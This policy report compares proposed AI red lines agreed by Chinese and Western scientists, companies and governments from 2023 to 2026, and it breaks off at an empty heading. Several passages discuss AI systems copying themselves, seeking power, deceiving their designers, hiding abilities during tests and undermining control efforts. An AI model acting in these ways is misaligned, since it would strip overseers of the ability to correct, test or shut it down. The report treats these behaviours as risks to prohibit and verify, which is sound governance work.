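# AI red lines as a possible point of agreement between Chinese and Western experts

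## What an AI red line is and who can agree to one

An AI red line is a prohibition on a specific AI behaviour or use that holds regardless of circumstances or benefits. The idea draws on arms control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares red lines with the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition rather than careful management. Since 2024, Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint lists of AI red lines, and in September 2025 a wider group of public figures asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

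Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some address misuse, such as using AI to help build a biological weapon. Others address loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

### Red lines, safety rules and thresholds

An ordinary safety rule allows an activity under certain conditions. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, is an example. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires developers of frontier models to assess "catastrophic risk" (events that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) and publish their assessments and their plans for reducing the risk. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans some applications outright, including public social scoring, however carefully they are engineered. Jackson and colleagues treat both laws as part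 of a shift towards enforceable red lines, but only the European bans are red lines in the strict sense.

Only some bad outcomes make good red lines. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and eight co-authors propose three criteria in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025): clarity (people can define and measure the forbidden behaviour), obvious unacceptability, and universality across places and times. They concede that several of their own examples fall short. Whether a system has given real help towards a weapon of mass destruction depends partly on what the user already knew, and defamation law differs between countries. Universality matters most for an agreement between rivals, because Beijing and Washington would need to draw the line in the same place.

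An intolerable-risk threshold is a level of severe risk, set in advance, above which a developer promises not to develop or deploy a model unless it reduces the risk enough. The term comes from the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the voluntary promises that companies made in May 2024 (the Seoul commitments). Each company promised to name the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company with sufficient safeguards may therefore proceed, whereas a red line applies regardless of safeguards.

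Thresholds also differ from red lines in who sets them. Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so two companies can keep the same promise and stop at different points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) lists the common kinds: capability thresholds (what a model can do), compute thresholds (how much computation went into it) and risk thresholds (how likely and how severe the harm would be). The paper gives detailed advice on setting thresholds but expressly does not draw red lines.

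People mix the two terms, in China as well as in the West. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, welcomed the Seoul commitments as an agreement to set out "red lines". Brian Tse, head of the Beijing-based enterprise Concordia AI, described red lines in a speech at the Seoul summit as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community". In an interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a red line is a threshold that triggers a large response from developers or governments. So two people can both favour "red lines" and disagree about whether anything should be forbidden.

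### Lines on behaviour and lines on use

A red line on behaviour limits what an AI system itself may do or be able to do, while a red line on use limits what people may do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons. Some harms call for both, and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's website, gives the example of impersonation. A line on use forbids people to direct a system to mimic somebody, even though the system could. A line on behaviour requires the developer to build a system that never passes itself off as human, even when a user tells it to.

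Russell and his co-authors expect authorities to enforce red lines on AI use mainly by penalising whoever breaks them, as with other laws on human conduct. For red lines on AI behaviour, they also want developers to meet requirements before deployment, as in aviation and nuclear power, because a fine cannot reverse some harms.

Lawmakers have more practice restricting how people use AI than restricting what AI systems can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules in places that host no frontier developer, so it leaves out both China and the United States. Prohibitions there address use nearly four times as often as capabilities. The scientists' best-known list, which they signed in Beijing in March 2024, consists entirely of limits on AI systems. Governments that adopted it would be writing a kind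 of law that most of them have seldom tried.

### Forbidding an act, forbidding an ability, requiring safeguards

Self-copying is the standard example of a red line on behaviour. People fear that a system that can copy itself to other machines could survive an attempt to shut it down. The OECD essay presents self-copying as easier to define than "power-seeking", because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. But authors have framed the limit in ways that would have quite different effects.

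Russell and his co-authors write that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". This rule forbids the act, so a system that could copy itself but never does complies with it. Enforcing the rule requires monitoring systems while they run, and a breach may be discovered only after a copy exists.

The scientists in Beijing went further and forbade the ability itself. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that no system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Under this wording, a developer has to show before release that the system cannot do this, and a record of good behaviour is not enough. This is hard to apply because the ability consists of ordinary skills and comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes results from tests in which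 the UK AI Security Institute gave two models, both since superseded, tasks relevant to autonomous replication. The models did well at obtaining computing power and unevenly at the rest. Somebody would have to decide how many of these tasks a model must do well to count as "able". It is also unclear whether a model counts as "able" if it has the skills but runs behind controls that stop it from acting alone.

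A third approach requires safeguards once the ability exists, without forbidding the ability or the act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines capability thresholds as "predefined model capabilities at which additional safety measures are deemed necessary". For self-copying, the developer tests whether the model has the ability. If it does, the developer must add protection, such as stricter security around the model or a human check on what it does, and may then proceed. Most company policies take this form, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one. Ministers at the Seoul summit also came close to this approach. They recognised replication without human approval as a possible source of severe risk and spoke of working with developers on safeguards such as human oversight, according to the text reproduced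 in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The choice of form matters most for an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. The developer cannot take back the release, monitor what every copy does or stop users from removing the safeguards. If such a model can copy itself, the other two kinds of rule offer little protection after release.

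All three forms leave some matters open. A criminal who orders a system to spread itself and helps it do so has arguably supplied the "human approval and assistance" that the Beijing wording requires, so prohibiting this would take a red line on how people use AI. The Beijing line also covers self-improvement, which is much harder to define than copying. One researcher in the interview study thought that, in general, the more precise a line is, the less closely it tracks the underlying danger: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes".

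### Scientists, companies and governments

Agreement "between China and the West" can mean agreement among scientists, companies or governments. Scientists can describe a danger and propose limits, but their agreement does not stop a training run or create a law. Companies decide what to build and release, but only for their own models. Governments can impose binding rules on the companies on their territory and make treaties with one another.

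Some people belong to more than one of these groups, so it is easy to read too much into a signature. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as an individual the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter of September 2025 (the Global Call). OpenAI is not on the letter's list of signatory organisations, but the Chinese developer Z.ai is.

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Track 2, or unofficial dialogue, is between experts who do not negotiate for their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are Track 2 meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) describes them as a complement to official initiatives. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes IDAIS statements and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration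 together as joint statements, although the Chinese and U.S. governments signed only the Bletchley Declaration.

Official talks can produce confidence-building measures instead of prohibitions. These are voluntary steps, such as a hotline, that lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what either may build. Since September 2026 the US administration's official term for artificial intelligence has been "super intelligence" (SI), which can mislead because it does not mean AI beyond human ability.

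### Four levels of commitment

A limit on AI can have anything from a shared phrase to an inspected treaty behind it. Four levels cover the range.

1. Common wording. People on both sides describe the same limit in similar words, but nobody with the power to enforce it has promised to do so. A statement that only scientists have signed stays at this level, however firm its language.
2. A signed political statement. A government, or a company speaking for its own models, has publicly accepted the limit. Breaking the promise costs reputation and carries no legal penalty.
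3. A domestic rule. A law or regulation binds developers or users in one jurisdiction, and an authority can act against those who break it.
4. An international obligation that can be verified. States have bound themselves to one another, and each has some way to check that the others comply.

Binding domestic rules are scarcer than the volume of AI policy suggests. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law. Binding rules also do not necessarily address the dangers that the scientists have in mind. According to the OECD essay, Chinese providers of generative AI must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. This requirement works as a prohibition, but it has little to do with self-copying.

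Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to cheat undetected. The organisers of the Global Call take as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. They want any AI treaty to contain a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it.

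An agreement between two sides is only as strong as the weaker side's commitment. If the United States has signed a statement and China has merely used similar words, the two share only common wording. Matching domestic rules are a special case because they can bind developers in both countries without creating any obligation between the governments, so either government can repeal its own rule without breaking a promise.

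### The main texts, 2023 to 2026

The table gives the type of signatory for each text and whether Chinese and US parties signed. The list of IDAIS meetings follows Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Two more Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. Three entries need a qualification:

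- Presidents Biden and Xi reached their agreement on AI and nuclear weapons at a meeting in November 2024, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites from Politico.
- The New Delhi declaration has the endorsement of 86 countries but, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), no concrete commitments.
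- The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names participants, and taking part is weaker than signing. They include a researcher from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute.

| Date | Text | Type of signatory | Chinese party | US party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford statement | Scientists | Yes | Yes |
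| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments | Yes | Yes |
| Mar 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing statement | Scientists | Yes | Yes |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Companies | Yes: Zhipu.ai; MiniMax and 01.ai from Feb 2025 | Yes: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Governments (27 countries and the EU) | No | Yes |
| Sept 2024 | IDAIS-Venice statement | Scientists | Yes | Yes |
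| Nov 2024 | Biden–Xi agreement on AI and nuclear weapons | Heads of state | Agreed at a meeting | Agreed at a meeting |
| July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai statement | Scientists | Yes | Yes |
| 22 Sept 2025 | Global Call | Individuals and organisations | Yes, no government | Yes, no government |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Governments (86 countries) and two international organisations | Yes | Yes |
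| Apr 2026 | IDAIS-London statement | Scientists and governance experts | Yes | Yes |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | Researchers, companies and institutes, as participants | Took part: CAICT | Took part: Anthropic and others |

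## What Chinese and Western scientists agreed, 2023 to 2026

Four scientists founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum has run the meetings with partner institutions since the second. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. The five meetings between October 2023 and April 2026 each ended in a joint statement.

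### Oxford, October 2023: red lines without a list

According to Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, more than 20 scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023, and only some of them signed the statement. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the text with 19 names in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) on 31 October, just before the first intergovernmental AI safety summit.

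The signatories recommended "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all its copies. They did not say what the lines should be. Developers would have to satisfy regulators before deployment, and also during training for the most advanced models, that their systems would not cross these lines.

Shutting down every copy of a system requires knowing where the copies are. The signatories therefore also asked for mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies and derivatives, and for governments to monitor large data centres. They wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and government agencies to put at least the same share into safety and governance research outside companies.

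The Chinese version is slightly stronger than the English in two places. In the English version, AI "may pose an existential risk" in the coming decades, but the Chinese has "will" instead of "may". The Chinese version also makes demonstrating safety to regulators a condition of approval, whereas the English has only that developers "should" do so.

### Beijing, March 2024: the five red lines

The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the second IDAIS meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024. The 24 signatories of IDAIS's Beijing statement called their list of five red lines "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at later meetings. Each red line has a qualifier that determines how much it forbids.

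1. Autonomous replication or improvement. No system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories included the creation of new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so the line also covers a model that builds its own successor. Read literally, the line requires both approval and assistance. A person who approves an automated research run and then takes no part in it has met only half of the condition.
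2. Power seeking. No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The signatories did not define "unduly". A system that obtains extra computing power to finish an assigned task has gained power in some sense, and the wording does not settle whether that is too much.
3. Assisting weapon development. No system should "substantially increase" anybody's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and none should breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The conventions supply treaty definitions that both governments have already accepted. "Substantially" is harder, because it requires a comparison with what the same people could do without AI. The signatories made no exception for states, so on its face the line would also stop a nuclear-armed government from using AI to design better warheads.
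4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks "autonomously" if they cause "serious financial losses" or harm on a similar scale. The signatories named no sum. A criminal who directs a model through an attack step by step arguably stays outside the line, because the system is not acting autonomously.
5. Deception. No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines. Lying to ordinary users does not breach this rule, and neither does an occasional misleading answer. In practice the line protects the other four, since a developer cannot show that a system is unable to copy itself if the system can hide that ability during tests.

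The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit AI systems from having certain abilities. The line on power seeking prohibits certain actions, and the line on weapons prohibits certain effects on what people can do. The replication line allows copying that humans approve and assist.

Summaries tend to leave out these details. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes a ban on developing systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". This omits "unduly" and "consistently", and it turns a rule against power-seeking acts into one against the ability to seek power. It therefore overstates what the scientists agreed to.

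The signatories attached a plan for enforcement. Governments would immediately begin to register models and training runs above set levels of computation or capability, so that each could see the most advanced AI within its borders and had some means of stopping dangerous models from spreading. National regulators would then adopt matching requirements. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of whether its rules met the global standard. This sanction would put less pressure on the United States or China, which have large markets of their own, than on a country whose developers need foreign customers.

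The scientists said developers should have to show "convincingly" that their systems would not cross the lines. Acceptable evidence included rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. The signatories also called for research to "operationalize these red lines", which implies that nobody had yet turned them into usable tests. They repeated the Oxford demand for a third of research budgets.

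The Beijing statement omits Oxford's proposed duty to shut down a system that has already crossed a line, although it would give governments ways to restrict the operation of dangerous models. On the second day, the scientists presented their proposal to Chinese company heads and senior officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers.

### Venice, September 2024: making developers prove safety

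The third meeting, from 5 to 8 September 2024, focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to the press release *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). It produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which sets out more detailed mechanisms than the other four statements. Its central proposal is a "safety assurance framework" that would require developers to show their own national authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing.

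The framework starts with early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to doing so. For self-copying, the threshold might be set where a model can rent computing power and move files to it but is still far from managing the whole process alone. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to submit a safety case, which in other branches of engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a design is safe. The signatories asked for a quantitative analysis that "would convince the scientific community". They considered testing insufficient because it gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Testers who fail to find a dangerous ability have not shown that it is absent. For sufficiently advanced systems, the safety case should also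 cover the developer's organisation, including its incentives and who is accountable.

Independent auditors would have enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims before deployment. For models above the early-warning thresholds, states could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. After release, developers would keep monitoring the model, and automatic checks would shut it down safely if someone ran it in a setting that the safety case did not cover.

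The framework sets a demanding standard. In the same statement, the signatories wrote that scientists had "not yet developed the necessary science" to control AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. If so, no developer could currently write a convincing safety case for such a system, and a strict regulator would have to hold it back until the science improved. The scientists presented the framework as building on companies' voluntary policies, but in this respect it goes well beyond them.

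Differences between two published versions suggest that the signatories, or their editors, had trouble deciding how much proof to demand. In the version in Gardels's *Noema* article, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a safety case shows that a design "achieves a low probability of harm", whereas in IDAIS's version it shows that the design "is safe". The *Noema* text also sets a target of a third of AI research and development funding for safety and verification, while the IDAIS text has only "a significant fraction".

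Two further proposals address what the Beijing lines left out. For emergency preparedness, national safety authorities would register models, report incidents to one another, agree on tripwires (signs of danger that set off a response) and prepare a global plan for severe incidents. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of measures. Governments could do much of this without first agreeing on where a red line lies, and it would still be useful after someone crossed one.

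The other proposal was for governments and philanthropists around the world to fund research into verification methods. These would let a state check a developer's test results, and whether promised safeguards are in place, without exposing private information. Later, the same methods might let one state check another's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. The proposed tools were independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. These methods were still a subject for research in 2024, so the Venice statement describes what governments would need in order to trust a red line but does not provide it.

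The scientists also asked states to keep cooperation on AI safety separate from their competition over AI capabilities. Gardels compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. The comparison is imperfect because a safety test for a frontier model also reveals something about its capabilities.

### Shanghai, July 2025: deception as a present danger

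The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's leading AI event. It focused on deception by AI systems and the possibility that they might escape human control. The 32 signatories of its statement wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and cited several examples and case studies. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that much of the statement repeats earlier ones, but that the earlier statements had described the risks as largely in the future.

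The signatories had seen existing systems work against safety measures, but escape from human control was still a forecast. Concordia AI quotes them as seeing "increasing evidence" that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". This does not settle whether any system has crossed the Beijing line on deception, which applies only to systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators.

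The statement makes three recommendations. Developers should have to test their models, have people attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after deployment. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design rather than made safe by later additions. The international community should establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines". IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes these as covering actions that AI must never take. An international body would coordinate standards and verification.

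Concordia AI calls these lines "behavioral", a shift in emphasis from Beijing, where three of the five lines forbade an ability. But a rule against certain acts works only if people can detect them, and the signatories' own evidence concerned systems that work against their supervisors. A system that behaves well when it detects a test would pass inspection, so verifying compliance would require more than a record of passed tests. This may be why the scientists also asked for safe design.

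One of the meeting's hosts, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published its own red lines at the conference a few days later. Its framework, written with Concordia AI, sets red lines and early-warning indicators in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled autonomous AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. This is close to the two-stage design from Venice. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow warning lines and red lines at the 2024 conference, before the Venice meeting, so Chinese researchers did not simply borrow the idea from the West.

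### London, April 2026: misuse by non-state actors

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its statement is about people who use AI to attack others, and it does not contain the words "red line". Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the English original and an official Chinese translation.

The signatories forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, by April 2027. They thought some damage was already likely. They expected the same development in biology, but more slowly. They pointed out that within two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on open-ended questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. Their evidence on practical help to amateurs was more limited.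 As of mid-2025, AI could assist non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

The main proposal on cyberattacks is for governments and developers to define capability thresholds together. A model that reached a threshold would have to undergo testing before deployment, and the developer would delay its release. The delay, which is "not necessarily permanent", would give time to assess the risk and repair weaknesses. Trusted defenders would receive early access so that they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers had the same tool. The signatories considered delay particularly important for open-weight models.

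The signatories said these thresholds should be "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but did not name the parties to the compact. It could be a contract between a government and its developers, a domestic law, or an agreement between states, and the Chinese term (法律契约, literally "legal contract") does not specify which. Only an agreement between states would bind the United States and China to each other.

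For biology, the scientists recommended that developers of closed models check users' identities, monitor use and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on such controls, so the scientists recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they conceded that this is "not a durable standalone solution". They also recommended that only vetted users have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets until defences improve. Finally, they called on countries to coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and on governments to protect critical infrastructure against cyberattacks and invest in detecting and containing biological threats.

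Loss of control appears only at the end, as one of the future risks that the trouble in cybersecurity should warn people about.

The English text defines "non-state actors" as individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese text defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm that works for a government would fall under the English definition but could fall outside the Chinese one. The difference may only be loose translation, since the English text also describes the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese text gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Negotiators drafting a treaty would have to resolve the difference in definitions.

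### Who signed

The table counts signatories of the first four statements by where they worked, not by nationality. It follows IDAIS's lists, with three adjustments. It includes Ya-Qin Zhang for Venice because one IDAIS page identifies him as a signatory, although another IDAIS list omits him. It lists Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, under Canada for Oxford and Beijing because she was then at the University of Toronto. It lists Fu Ying, a Chinese governance expert for whom IDAIS gives no affiliation, under China. The last column counts staff of the Safe AI Forum and of FAR.AI, the non-profit from which the forum grew.

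| Statement | Total | China | United States | Canada | United Kingdom | Elsewhere or not stated | Organisers' staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Venice, 2024 | 32 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Chinese participation was substantial after the first meeting. The American share was small. Apart from the organisers, only three signatories of the five red lines worked at US institutions. "Western" agreement here means that a few researchers in North America and Britain agreed, several of whom signed more than one statement. Seven people signed all four statements: the four founders, Hadfield, and two of the organisers. The founders also signed in London, according to Tsinghua University.

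Company employees signed too. The Beijing list includes the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance but nobody from a Western frontier developer. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, signed in Shanghai. None of the four lists shows a signatory from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. Some signatories also hold posts in or close to government.

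### Which lines lasted

Concern about weapons has lasted longest. In Oxford the scientists warned that AI might help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, in Beijing they made this a red line, and in London they returned to it at length. The Beijing line covered all weapons of mass destruction and all "actors", including states, but the London proposals cover only biological misuse by non-state actors. The narrower scope is easier for governments to accept, since it wouldn't require them to give up anything in their own weapons programmes.

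Cyberattacks became more important in the later London thresholds, which mainly concern people who use an AI system to attack. The earlier Beijing line covered only systems that attack "autonomously", so it left out criminals who use AI as a tool.

The Venice signatories adopted all five Beijing lines by reference, including the limits on loss of control, and deception became the main subject in Shanghai. Nine months later, the London statement had no provisions on deception, self-copying, self-improvement or power seeking. The limit on power seeking was always the weakest of these, because nobody had defined the word "unduly" in it.

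The London statement, the most recent, sets no limit on what an AI system may do by itself, so a government that relied on it alone would miss the earlier red lines. The omission is probably due to the organisers' choice of AI-enabled attacks as the subject, rather than a change of mind among the scientists. The same four founders signed the statement, and its closing paragraph still warns about loss of control. However, the scientists had promised in Beijing to extend their list of red lines, and neither the Venice nor the London statement adds to it.

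Two supporting demands also weakened. Registration of powerful models appears in the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements but not in the London one. The call to spend a third of research budgets on safety became a call for "a significant fraction" in Venice and "sustained investment" in London.

### From prohibitions to thresholds

The Venice and London statements both contain thresholds, but only the Venice thresholds are tied to red lines. Each serves as an early warning that a model may be approaching a red line. A developer whose model reaches the threshold must prove that the model will not cross the line, and crossing it remains prohibited. Under the London statement, a developer whose model reaches a threshold must test the model and wait, and may release it once the testers and defenders have finished their work.

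Agreement is easier because governments do not have to renounce a capability they may want, and a delay of some months is easier to accept than a permanent ban. Testers can also measure skill at finding software vulnerabilities more readily than they can measure undue influence. Both governments have reason to fear criminals and terrorists with access to AI, whichever country built the model. The London scientists asked each leading AI country to develop its own capacity for testing, so neither side would have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

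It also weakens the agreement, partly for the same reasons. If each country tests its own models, neither can be sure that the other applies the threshold honestly. The international audit in the Beijing statement would have addressed this, but the London statement has no equivalent. A legal compact would be firmer than a voluntary promise, but the scientists had already called in Beijing for multilateral agreements with enforcement, so the legal form is not clearly an improvement.

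The more serious weakness of the London thresholds is that they govern release. This suits misuse, because most criminals cannot use a model until a developer makes it available, but not loss of control. A system could copy itself or train its successor on the developer's own computers before anybody has decided whether to release it. The Oxford and Venice statements both covered this period. The Oxford statement required developers to demonstrate safety during training, and the Venice statement would have let states require approval before further training.

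Thresholds still leave open the political question of where to set the limit. Dong Ting, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require. But in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong also calls it "naive" to expect verification to take politics out of technology, and gives the placement of red lines as an example. The London signatories left governments and developers to set the level of the cyber threshold, so American and Chinese officials could both endorse the statement and still delay different models.

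## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and how governments answered it

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the scientists' request to governments, urging them to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Its signatories, who include all four founders of IDAIS, want the lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They warn of engineered pandemics, large-scale disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and expect meaningful human control over AI to become harder in the coming years.

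The letter is four paragraphs long and lists no red lines. It also leaves unclear how absolute the lines should be. The signatories want them to build on companies' voluntary commitments and to hold all advanced developers to "shared thresholds", but thresholds usually let a developer proceed if it has adequate safeguards. A government could therefore claim to have met the request without prohibiting anything.

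Three organisations launched the letter with 20 partners: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and CHAI, Russell's research centre. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The organisers planned a second presentation at UN headquarters three days later. A speech at the UN publicises a letter but gives it no formal standing, which would require a government to turn it into a draft resolution.

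### Who signed

At the launch, the organisers counted more than 200 prominent individuals, 70 organisations and nine former heads of state or ministers among the call's supporters. By July 2026, ten months later, they counted more than 300 individuals, more than 90 organisations and 11 former heads of state or ministers.

The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Beijing-AISI also signed as an organisation, as did the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai, the developer that joined the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai.

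Staff of Western laboratories signed only as individuals. Besides Jakub Pachocki, they include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. None of their employers signed, so on paper Z.ai has gone further than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Signing required little of Z.ai, since the letter's demands are directed at governments and not at the companies that sign it.

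Most of the politicians have left office, including former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta. Those still in office are mainly legislators, such as Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator. Audrey Tang, whom the organisers list as Taiwan's cyber ambassador, comes closest to representing a government's executive branch.

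No government is on the list. The organisers report contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries in their account of progress up to mid-2026, but they don't report any government endorsement of the letter. They would have had good reason to announce one.

### Ten examples and no list

The organisers publish ten examples of possible red lines, six on uses of AI and four on the behaviour of AI systems. They name a precedent for some of the ten.

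| Example | What people or systems would be forbidden to do | Precedent that the organisers name |
|---|---|---|
| Use: nuclear weapons | Delegate launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Agreement between the United States and China |
| Use: autonomous weapons | Kill people with weapons that lack meaningful human control and clear human accountability | None |
| Use: surveillance | Use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics |
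| Use: impersonation | Deceive users into believing that they are dealing with a human | None |
| Use: children | Generate child sexual abuse material, or enable hidden or manipulative contact with minors | None |
| Use: persuasion | Manipulate large populations with systems that persuade better than human experts | None |
| Behaviour: cyberattack | Release, without controls, AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | None |
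| Behaviour: weapons of mass destruction | Deploy systems that help to develop such weapons | The biological and chemical weapons conventions |
| Behaviour: self-replication | Develop or deploy systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | "Consensus from high-level Chinese and US Scientists" |
| Behaviour: termination | Develop systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them | The Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018 |

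The precedents carry very different weight. The line on nuclear weapons rests on an understanding between two heads of state, while the line on termination comes from guidelines that experts and civil society groups supported.

The self-replication line is looser than the IDAIS wording the organisers appeal to, because it requires human authorisation but not human assistance. The organisers also added "significantly" to the rule on self-improvement and left out the Beijing lines on power seeking and deceiving developers.

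Other examples would be hard to apply. The cyber line would cover, among other things, systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Whether a model crosses that line depends partly on how good the defenders are, so the same model could be forbidden one year and allowed the next. The termination line, read literally, would rule out open-weight frontier models, since nobody can shut down every copy. A developer that publishes its model weights could sign the letter and still oppose this line.

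The organisers say they do not focus on endorsing any particular red line, and that definitions must come from "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". This division of labour is reasonable, since diplomats are unlikely to adopt a text that activists have already finished. It also meant the signatories did not have to agree on any of the ten examples.

### A "lowest common denominator"?

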